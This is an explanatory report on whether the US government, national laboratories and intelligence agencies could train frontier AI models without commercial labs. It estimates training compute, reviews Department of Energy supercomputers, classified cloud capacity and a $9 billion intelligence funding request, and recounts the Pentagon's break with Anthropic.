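# The capacity of governments and classified programs to build frontier AI without commercial labs

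## What does building a frontier model take, and what would it mean for a government to do it alone?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. As of late 2026, nearly all of them come from commercial labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments use these models and fund AI research, but none has publicly shown a frontier model of its own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that AI supercomputers in private industry had outpaced those in government and academia.

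A government could build its own model openly, perhaps through a national laboratory such as Los Alamos or Argonne in the United States. The state owns such laboratories, but contractors often run them. The government could also build the model in a classified program, whose content, and sometimes existence, is secret by law.

A government building a frontier model would be trying to produce the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and modify it. Developers set the weights in two phases. In pre-training, which is usually the larger phase, the model processes an enormous body of general data and learns to predict it. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

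### The inputs

Both phases run on specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. Much of the public evidence about compute comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the industry. Since chips differ widely in speed, Epoch measures any stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total speed. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia's newer GB200 at 2.53 H100-equivalents. These are theoretical speeds, and real performance varies.

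The chips need a data centre with a large supply of electricity. A GB200 with its share of the surrounding equipment draws about 2.1 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 209 megawatts. For cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* adds about 20 per cent at sites run by hyperscalers (the few companies with very large fleets of data centres, such as Google and Amazon) and 40 per cent elsewhere. In the United States, a classified program would also need official accreditation as a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF) for any room that holds the most sensitive secrets. The computers inside would normally sit on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet.

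Data is the least publicly documented input. Labs combine text, code and images from the web with synthetic data generated by other models. In a LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) estimates that there is still enough unique data to pre-train the leading models of 2026, but that supply will fall short from 2027. Developers would then have to repeat data or find more.

Money buys most of this, but not the knowledge of how to use it. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) pre-trained its Grok 4 model on more data than any earlier model had received, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had made. Labs find such improvements by testing training recipes before they commit to a long run.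 Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that some advances help more as compute grows, which favours developers with large machines. It also judges that the labs with the most compute probably have the best researchers. Those labs pay more, with early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic about twice those at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The company's filing to go public includes much larger spending plans, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Customers pay a growing share of these bills. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by August.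 A government program, especially a secret one, would have no comparable income and would depend on public budgets.

### The size of a training run

Engineers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A simple product gives the figure:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower memory and links. They assume a lower 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate its attempts before training can use them.

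Take 100,000 GB200 chips, running for 100 days at 25 per cent utilisation. At 8-bit precision each chip has a peak of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Much pre-training uses 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed to 2.5 × 10^15. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so:

100,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.25 × 8,640,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is almost exactly the size of the largest training run in Epoch AI's public summary, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and according to the same summary, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run of late 2026 would be close to 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Growth may have been less steady, though. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor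 because it put more effort into post-training. Nesov guesses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the leading models of 2026, "probably" including Anthropic's Mythos 5. Labs rarely publish their training compute, so the current frontier could be anywhere from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

The hardware is easier to see, since satellites can photograph it. The largest known site by computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile from August 2026, lists it at 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts, with a capital cost (spending on long-lived assets, in this industry mostly data centres and chips) of $35.8 billion. The Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, had more power in November, about 1,037 megawatts, but its chips do less computing per watt. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about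 80 per cent of the time. A larger site could also have gone unnoticed, because the data centres in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* account for only about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute.

If all of Colossus 2 worked on one model, at the same 25 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, it would deliver about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days and could repeat a run of Grok 4's size in three weeks. In practice, the whole site probably does not work on one model. SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre whether or not a network joins them. The largest cluster that trains one model may therefore be much smaller than the largest site.

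The computing capacity needed to match the frontier also keeps growing. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, a government that took 14 months to copy today's record-holding site would open it with a quarter of the new record-holder's capacity.

### What the rest of the compute does

A lab needs far more chips than its final training run uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind had perhaps 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI used about half of its compute that year for research and development and the other half to serve its users.

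Even within research and development, the final training run is a small part of the spending. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. For OpenAI in 2024, the final runs took 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, whose stock-market filings supplied the data, spent far less in total, and their final runs took 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models account for most of the remainder. These percentages refer to dollars. Because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, the final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the computing operations performed.

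A state program could use less compute because it would not have to serve a billion users, which took about half of OpenAI's compute. Experiments are harder to skip, though a follower can in principle learn from the leaders which ideas work and spend more of its budget on the final training run. MiniMax's higher share of spending on the final run fits that expectation but Z.ai's share doesn't, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

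Their method, which assumes $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, also gives a rough cost. At 25 per cent utilisation, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on H800s would cost between $0.8 billion and $1.7 billion. If final runs make up between a tenth and just under a quarter of R&D compute, total development would cost roughly $4 billion to $18 billion, before salaries. That share is based on only three companies, and newer chips do the same work for less money. Still, a government that budgeted only for the final run would need several times that amount.

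### Degrees of independence

"A government model" can describe arrangements that have little in common. The table sets them out from the most dependent to the least.

| Arrangement | What the state does | What it still needs from AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Using a company's service | Sends queries to a model on the company's computers | Everything, including permission to continue |
| Running company weights on state machines | Holds a copy, if need be on an air-gapped network | Every new version, and usually technical support |
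| Adapting an open-weight model | Downloads weights that anyone may download and does its own post-training | The original pre-training, and the release of later models |
| Hiring contractors to train a model | Pays, sets the aims and owns the weights | The contractors' staff and methods, often their chips |
| Taking over a company's people and chips | Directs an existing lab by purchase or by law | Staff who are willing to stay |
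| Training from scratch with state staff | Carries out every stage itself | Published research, and recruits who learned the work in industry |

These arrangements differ in practice when the companies stop cooperating. An agency that relies on a company's service loses the model as soon as the company withdraws access. An agency that holds the weights keeps a working model, but it falls behind as the frontier advances. Only a state that can repeat pre-training, with its own people or with people it commands, can keep pace by itself.

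Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes it harder to say whether a government built a model alone. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. A state laboratory that did the same could run every stage with its own staff and still depend on a commercial lab for part of its model's ability.

A government that seized OpenAI or Anthropic would gain researchers, weights and rental contracts, but few of the chips the lab uses. Epoch AI points out that both labs own very little of their hardware and rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The state would have to compel or pay those firms to provide it. This may change, since Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini. SpaceXAI already owns the chips in Colossus 2.

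Every one of these arrangements relies on commercial chipmakers. American labs train on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and a US national laboratory would have to buy from the same kind of supplier. China's main domestic alternative comes from Huawei, also a company. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents at a capital cost of $6.4 billion, roughly two and a half times the cost of Colossus 2 per unit of compute. Software is a further handicap for Chinese chips, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips where they can get them. For a government, building a frontier model "alone" can therefore only mean building it without the commercial labs, while still relying on industry.

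### What would count as matching the frontier

The simplest measure is the capability lag, the number of months another program takes to match a level of capability after the commercial frontier reaches it. Compute gives a first approximation. If frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, a program whose largest run is one-fifth the size of the leader's is 12 months behind by this estimate. A run one-tenth the size implies a lag of about 17 months, and a run one-hundredth the size about 34. The estimated lag in months is 12 × ln(*r*) / ln(5), where *r* is the size of the leader's largest run divided by the size of the program's. The real lag will be shorter if the program benefits from better methods that others have since discovered, and longer if its data or staff are worse.

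Breadth of ability also matters, because a single score can overstate how capable a model is. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office work. None met the standard it sets for employees, including the two that led its index of benchmark results. A government model might match the best commercial systems at finding software flaws but be mediocre at most other things. Such a model would not match the frontier, even if it fully satisfied the agency that ordered it.

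Both measures bear on the claim, made in debates over international AI agreements, that restricting companies would not stop frontier development but only move it into state or classified programs. This shift is called migration here. The claim assumes that a government could continue the work at close to the companies' level after they had to stop.

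## How much computing power do the US national laboratories have?

In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer in the world belonged to the US government. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 Nvidia chips and cost about $200 million. By March 2025 the most powerful was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 newer chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Its hardware cost about $7 billion.

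These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which uses a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. The dataset draws on company announcements, web searches and the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It includes a machine if its chips suited AI training and it had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer when the machine opened. Governments and universities owned about 60 per cent of the total performance in 2019 and about 15 per cent in 2025. Companies' share rose from just under 40 per cent to about 80 per cent, and joint public-private projects account for the rest.

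The performance of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year over this period, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company systems. Over six years, this difference compounds to a factor of about eight. Epoch AI gives almost the same rates for total installed capacity, 1.8-fold for public systems and 2.7-fold for company systems.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so one large addition could shift the shares noticeably. Governments tend to publish more about their machines than companies do, which suggests that the true public share was below 15 per cent. Any secret government machines would raise it, since outsiders could not count them. The direction of the change is much more certain than the exact percentages.

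### The Energy Department's machines

The largest known US government supercomputers belong to the Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees 17 national laboratories. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons through the laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. DOE's Office of Science supports open research at Oak Ridge, Argonne and elsewhere. The weapons laboratories also do some open science, so the table separates the machines by use.

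| Machine and laboratory | Main use | AI chips | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Livermore | Nuclear weapons | About 45,000 AMD MI300A | In service since 2024 |
| Venado, Los Alamos | National security | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper | On a classified network since 2025 |
| Mission, Los Alamos | National security | 2,160 Nvidia Rubin | Planned for 2027–28 |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | Open science | About 37,000 AMD MI250X | In service since 2022 |
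| Aurora, Argonne | Open science | About 64,000 Intel | In service |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Open science and paying users | Just over 4,000 AMD MI355X | Opened in November 2026 |
| Equinox, Argonne | Open science | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Still being set up in May 2026 |
| Solstice, Argonne | Open science and industry | 100,000 Nvidia, first Blackwell, later Vera Rubin | In development |
| Vision, Los Alamos | Open science | 1,298 Nvidia Rubin | Planned for 2027–28 |
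| Discovery, Oak Ridge | Open science | AMD MI430X | Delivery due in 2028 |

El Capitan is the labs' largest machine for weapons work. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranked it second in the world in June, behind a Chinese system, and TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten in November. Its 11.34 million listed cores, at 252 per chip, come to 45,000 chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts its AI performance at 22 per cent of the original Colossus, which works out to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. That is 4 per cent of Colossus 2 and about 2.5 per cent of the compute OpenAI had access to at the end of 2025.

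Venado is far smaller, but it already runs commercial models on a classified network. NNSA (2025) announced that the machine was running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models and that researchers at all three weapons laboratories shared it. The laboratories can therefore use a capable model for classified work without training one.

Mission is the next machine for national security work at Los Alamos. NNSA (2026) expects full deployment of Mission and its open-science counterpart, Vision, in 2027 and 2028. TechDefused gives the chip counts in the table and lists a third system, Veritas, with 576 Rubin chips. Mission will have about 2 per cent as many chips as Solstice. The department's big expansion in AI hardware is therefore for unclassified work. A secret training program at the scale of Solstice would need to take over that machine or find another one.

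Lux is the labs' newest unclassified supercomputer. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that it debuted at number 14, and *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) describes it as live a few days later. Oak Ridge National Laboratory rates it at 20 exaflops (20 × 10^18 operations per second) for 8-bit training, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Its successor, Discovery, is due in 2028, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. AMD puts the combined public and private investment in the two machines at $1 billion, about a thirty-sixth of the capital cost of Colossus 2.

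Equinox appears to be late. Nvidia (2025) expected it in the first half of 2026, but gentic.news reports that in a May 2026 talk, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck described it as still being set up. Argonne National Laboratory's undated web page *Genesis Mission* describes both Equinox and Solstice as in early stages of development. Once complete, Equinox would provide only about 25,000 H100-equivalents.

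The department also has several smaller systems. According to MEA Tech Watch, Tuolumne, at Livermore, is El Capitan's companion for open science, and Sandia's El Dorado helps prepare software for weapons work. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes three more, Minerva, Janus and Tara, which mostly run trained models or help train staff. Oracle also gives DOE researchers access to Nvidia chips in its cloud under the same partnership that covers Solstice. These arrangements widen access to AI but do not add a machine on the scale of a commercial training cluster.

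### Why a simulation machine may be poor at training

Most of the older machines simulate physical systems such as nuclear explosions, the climate or new materials, so their TOP500 speeds are a poor guide to how well they would train a language model.

Number precision accounts for much of the difference. The TOP500 test solves a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits. Simulations often need that accuracy because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can be trained with much less precise numbers, usually 16-bit or 8-bit, which modern chips process far faster. A Vera Rubin rack for scientific centres holds up to 144 chips. Nvidia (2026) rates it at more than 7 exaflops for AI but only 5 petaflops at 64-bit precision, a ratio of about 1,400 to one.

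Comparisons that ignore precision can be very misleading. In the May talk, Buck put Solstice at 5,000 exaflops and called that five times the entire TOP500 list. But the TOP500 measures 64-bit arithmetic. At that precision, 100,000 Rubin chips would peak at about 3.5 exaflops, only a quarter more than El Capitan's 2.8.

According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the director of Oak Ridge said that Lux would have three times El Capitan's AI performance. But at 8-bit precision, Lux is rated at 20 exaflops and El Capitan at about 87. The director may have compared Lux's theoretical peak of 40 exaflops at 4-bit precision with the 16.7 exaflops measured on El Capitan in an AI benchmark, which used a different kind of arithmetic.

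A slow network also lowers utilisation in AI training. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers spread it over many, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly and combine their updates to the model after each training step. Many simulations put less strain on the network because each chip handles one region of space and exchanges data mainly with the chips handling neighbouring regions.

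Hardware makers design AI and scientific systems differently. Nvidia's standard AI racks join 72 chips through very fast links, while the Vera Rubin version it offers to scientific centres joins them in groups of four. Data that leaves a group travels over a slower network. Frontier and El Capitan both use Slingshot-11 for this network, which is fast by ordinary standards. Both machines could train a large model, but probably at lower utilisation than a cluster a commercial lab designed for training.

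A national laboratory divides its machine among many projects, while a commercial lab can give one team most of a cluster for months. Oak Ridge allocates time on Lux in node-hours, where a node is a server with eight AI chips. It has 3.5 million node-hours a year and reserves half for the Genesis Mission, the government's program of AI for science. The other half is for AMD, which helped pay for the machine, and for public or private partners that buy time. A 100-day run on 500 nodes would take 1.2 million node-hours, more than two-thirds of the Genesis Mission's annual share.

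A government could change these priorities in an emergency. On El Capitan it would have to suspend nuclear weapons work, and on Lux it would also have to deal with the paying partners.

### What Solstice could train

Solstice, planned for Argonne, outside Chicago, is the only announced Department of Energy machine close in size to a commercial training cluster. The government will not pay for it alone. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) refers to "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry", and Nvidia's announcement promises "industry investments and use cases". Neither announcement specifies who owns the chips, what share of the cost the government will pay or how the partners will divide the machine's time.

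How much of Solstice the government can use will depend on terms the partners have not yet published. Lux is the nearest precedent, with half its time set aside for the government's science program, but the Solstice partners could agree on a different arrangement. Until they publish the terms, it would be wrong to count all 100,000 chips as government compute.

With the Blackwell chips originally announced, the whole machine could perform 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 16-bit precision. That matches the example in the previous section and is about the size of Grok 4's training run.

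The later description, with Vera Rubin chips, requires more care. Buck's figure of 5,000 exaflops implies 50 petaflops per chip. Nvidia gives a similar speed elsewhere, 60 exaflops for 1,152 Rubin chips. But this is the rating for 4-bit arithmetic, which developers mainly use to run finished models. TechSpot reports that a Vera Rubin rack performs 3.6 exaflops at 4 bits and 1.2 exaflops at 8 bits for training. Taking the same one-third for Solstice gives about 1,670 exaflops, or 1.67 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Over 100 days:

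(1.67 × 10^21) × 0.25 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP

The next table applies the same method to other machines, all at 8-bit precision. Using 16-bit numbers would at least halve the results.

| Machine | 8-bit peak (exaflops) | FLOP in 100 days at 25% utilisation | Multiple of Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 20 | 4.3 × 10^25 | 0.09 |
| El Capitan | 87 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 0.4 |
| Solstice with Blackwell | 500 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2 |
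| Solstice with Vera Rubin | 1,670 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 7 |
| Colossus 2, for comparison | 2,200 | 4.7 × 10^27 | 9 |

El Capitan, the best machine DOE has today for this purpose, would be roughly 7 to 24 months behind the estimated frontier range of 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Solstice with Vera Rubin chips would fall within that range, at nearly three times Nesov's estimate for the leading models of 2026. If the government had all of Solstice now, it would have enough compute for the final training run of a frontier model.

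Solstice does not exist yet, though, and frontier training runs are still growing. If it opened at the end of 2027, after another year of fivefold growth in training compute, a 100-day run on it would be between zero and 14 months behind the frontier. If the government received only half the machine's time, the lag would grow by about five months. These estimates cover only the final training run. A laboratory that also used Solstice for experiments would have much less computing power left for that run.

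The assumed utilisation could also be too high. Chips calculate faster at lower precision, but data does not always reach them proportionally faster, so 8-bit training may use a smaller share of peak performance. However, a government could run the machine for longer than 100 days. The choice of chip affects the result more than either adjustment would, since it more than triples it.

### The Genesis Mission and the laboratories' own models

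The government is building these supercomputers mainly to speed up science. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put DOE in charge. The program aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). To do this, it plans to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, experiments and data, and to give researchers AI tools that work across them.

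By July 2026 the Genesis Mission had chosen its first 278 projects, and the White House cited more than $5 billion in federal commitments. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) also describes a consortium of more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. Their work ranges from chronic disease and the power grid to faster weapons design. Some of the money may come at the expense of other research, though Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the mission, has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

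None of this is a plan to build a general-purpose model to compete with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. The announcements for Solstice say that researchers will use it to "develop and train new frontier models", but for open science. Argonne also contributes to a Genesis program called the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, which develops shared scientific models, software agents and safety tests. Scientific models like these could be very good at predicting the behaviour of a material or a fusion plasma without being able to write software or conduct a long investigation.

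Private companies will also train their own models on these government supercomputers. Arena Physica, for example, plans to use Lux to train the next version of its model for predicting electromagnetic fields, according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026).

The best-known attempt by a national laboratory to train its own language models is Argonne's AuroraGPT, named after the Aurora supercomputer. Its early models had about 7 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Training a model of that size on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one six-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

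Lux could supply that much in about five hours at 25 per cent utilisation. The laboratories could train much larger models on their existing hardware, so a shortage of chips cannot be the only reason they have not done so. For general-purpose work they have mostly used models from elsewhere. Argonne runs a range of language models for its researchers, and Los Alamos installed OpenAI's models on Venado.

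## What can US intelligence agencies and the military run or train themselves?

US intelligence agencies and the military also rely on language models trained by companies and rent most of the computers that run them. The agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon Web Services' cloud networks, according to a May 2026 New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*.

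### Classified clouds and clusters

In a classified cloud, as in a commercial one, a company owns and maintains the servers and its customers pay to use them. But the data centres are physically separate from the company's other sites, follow stricter security rules and use air-gapped networks. The Department of Defense (DOD) sorts clouds into impact levels. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, level 6 classified data, and level 7 top-secret and other highly sensitive material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

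In 2025 Amazon announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud services. In June 2026 it launched a Secret Cloud for contractors' classified work and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). These sums can't be converted into a number of AI chips, because a government cloud also needs storage and ordinary servers.

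The government owns some classified machines too, such as Venado at Los Alamos. Outsiders know much less about machines owned by the intelligence agencies, whose detailed budgets are secret. The House Intelligence Committee complained in July 2026 that agencies leave a "significant" amount of funding out of even the budget documents they send to lawmakers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The public evidence therefore gives only a minimum for classified computing.

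MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, has operated a small, well-documented cluster of 248 Nvidia H100 chips in Ashburn, Virginia, since late 2024. MITRE's *Pioneering the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says agencies can use it to train and test their own models, for example for weather forecasting, cybersecurity or imagery analysis. The chips could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days at 16-bit precision and 25 per cent utilisation. That is enough to train one of Argonne's early AuroraGPT models about six times, but a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. The cluster is approved only for unclassified data.

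The most explicit public plan for training models on classified computers comes from CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the largest labs, and Leidos, a defence contractor. CoreWeave (2026) announced in July that it planned to offer its cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres for training and running models. Leidos would handle security design, help with accreditation and deal with the agencies. A classified program could then use the same kind of equipment and software as the commercial labs.

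This is still only a plan. The announcement lists features that the companies have "envisioned", gives no number of chips or opening date, and makes the choice of hardware depend partly on federal funding. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes the constraint as clearance rather than chips. That may be true for CoreWeave, which already has large numbers of chips. The agencies had the opposite problem in 2026, because they had accredited sites that could not take the newest hardware.

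### The Grace Blackwell shortage

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies were struggling to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified cloud networks. Those versions required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the classified networks did not have enough of them. Chips were scarce everywhere, and Anthropic had at times rationed its customers' use. But the agencies had also not set aside enough money in earlier years for buildings that could hold the new hardware.

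Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems need far more power and cooling than ordinary servers. A standard 72-chip rack and its share of the surrounding equipment use roughly 150 kilowatts, compared with typically about 10 for a conventional server rack. Fans cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so the system pumps liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. A secure data centre built for air-cooled servers usually lacks the pipes, pumps and electrical supply for this. The government therefore needs specialised data centres for these chips, according to The Next Web.

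Companies cannot easily convert an ordinary data centre to classified use, so moving the work to an existing commercial site would not solve the problem quickly. Agencies could run some tasks on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets. New models reach unclassified government systems with much less delay. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public in July 2026 and made them available to federal customers in August (Defense One, 2026).

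Frontier models differed in their hardware requirements, and Anthropic's Mythos could run on the previous generation of chips, though less efficiently than on the new ones. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorised the NSA to keep using Mythos to get around the shortage, even though the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August the NSA was still using versions of Mythos experimentally.

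The account of the shortage comes from current and former officials, most of them unnamed. A White House spokesman complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but declined to discuss the shortage. The funding request and the exception for Mythos make the officials' account more credible.

Agencies that did not have enough Grace Blackwell systems to run the latest commercial models were very far from being able to train one on the same networks, because training takes far more hardware. A single 72-chip rack has about 13 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a model with several trillion parameters. An agency could therefore start running a model on a few racks and add more as its analysts used it more. The earlier example of a 100,000-chip training run would take about 1,400 racks.

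### The $9 billion request

The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to close the gap, but Congress must also approve it. The White House also began redirecting $800 million from existing budgets to buy computing capacity sooner. The $9 billion equals 11 per cent of the $81.9 billion that the administration requested for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2027. The $81.9 billion figure comes from *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), published by ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies.

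The capital cost of Colossus 2 gives a rough idea of what this money could buy. At the same price per unit of compute, $9 billion would buy about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or 110,000 GB200 chips. The chips would need around 280 to 320 megawatts of power, including cooling and other overheads. The $800 million would buy about 25,000 H100-equivalents, the planned size of Argonne's Equinox.

If the agencies put all 110,000 chips in one place, a 100-day run at 25 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision would perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's training run. The request could therefore, in principle, pay for a serious training cluster. But it is reportedly meant to let several agencies run models, and they would probably spread the chips over several sites. Secure construction could also cost more than Colossus 2 did. Even with immediate funding, the agencies would have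 faced a significant delay before Amazon and other providers could build the data centres.

For such a request, Congress normally passes an authorization act to permit the spending, then an appropriations act to provide the money. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its authorization bill 14 to 3 on 20 May 2026. Its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the amounts in a classified schedule. The bill's 11 public sections on AI cover subjects such as sharing threat information with developers, labelling AI output and testing models for security flaws. None of them funds chips or requires an agency to train a model.

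The House Intelligence Committee passed its own version on 20 July. According to the committee's summary, the bill would "significantly" increase funding for accessing and using frontier models, but the public text contains no figures. The wording suggests that lawmakers expected agencies to obtain these models from companies. Last year Congress passed the intelligence authorization as part of the annual defence authorization act. This year's defence act was still under debate in September, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

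The appropriations bills were moving slowly too. House appropriators advanced their defence bill in June by 34 votes to 27, with added language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases (Picon, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, 2026). The Senate version, which covers both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, was still a committee draft on 15 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026). The Pentagon also has its own AI request for the year, the AI Arsenal. Six months after the shortage became public, there was no public sign that Congress had approved the $9 billion, though it could have provided some of it through a classified provision.

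### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon decided to remove the main language model from its classified networks. Its handling of the removal is a practical test of how much it depended on commercial labs.

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's security requirements for classified work. The following summer, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. But for some time, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified systems, where the software company Palantir hosted it.

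Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that Pentagon leaders recognised the risk of depending on one AI supplier after the raid that captured Venezuela's president. Anthropic had called Palantir to ask whether the operation had used its models. Michael called this "a whoa moment", according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, because it showed that the Pentagon was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". He worried that Anthropic might shut off access during an operation.

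Anthropic and DOD were also arguing over their contract. Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while DOD demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. In early March 2026, DOD formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries, and began a six-month phase-out. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

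The Pentagon neither compelled Anthropic to hand over a model nor announced a plan to train a replacement. Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department was pursuing multiple language models for "government-owned environments". Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) also reported his estimate that it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations off Anthropic's products.

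Stanley's phrase refers to the computers on which the models run, not to models built by the government. In May DOD announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for its level 6 and level 7 networks. Some of these companies supply models and others mainly supply computing, and it was unclear whether all eight already had security authorisation.

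A company can keep control of a model even when it runs on a classified network. OpenAI's national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, said that its contract allowed deployment only through a cloud interface, so military software could send queries to the model but the military could not build it into weapons or other equipment. OpenAI presented this restriction as a safeguard, but it also means that the Pentagon replaced one supplier's conditions with another's.

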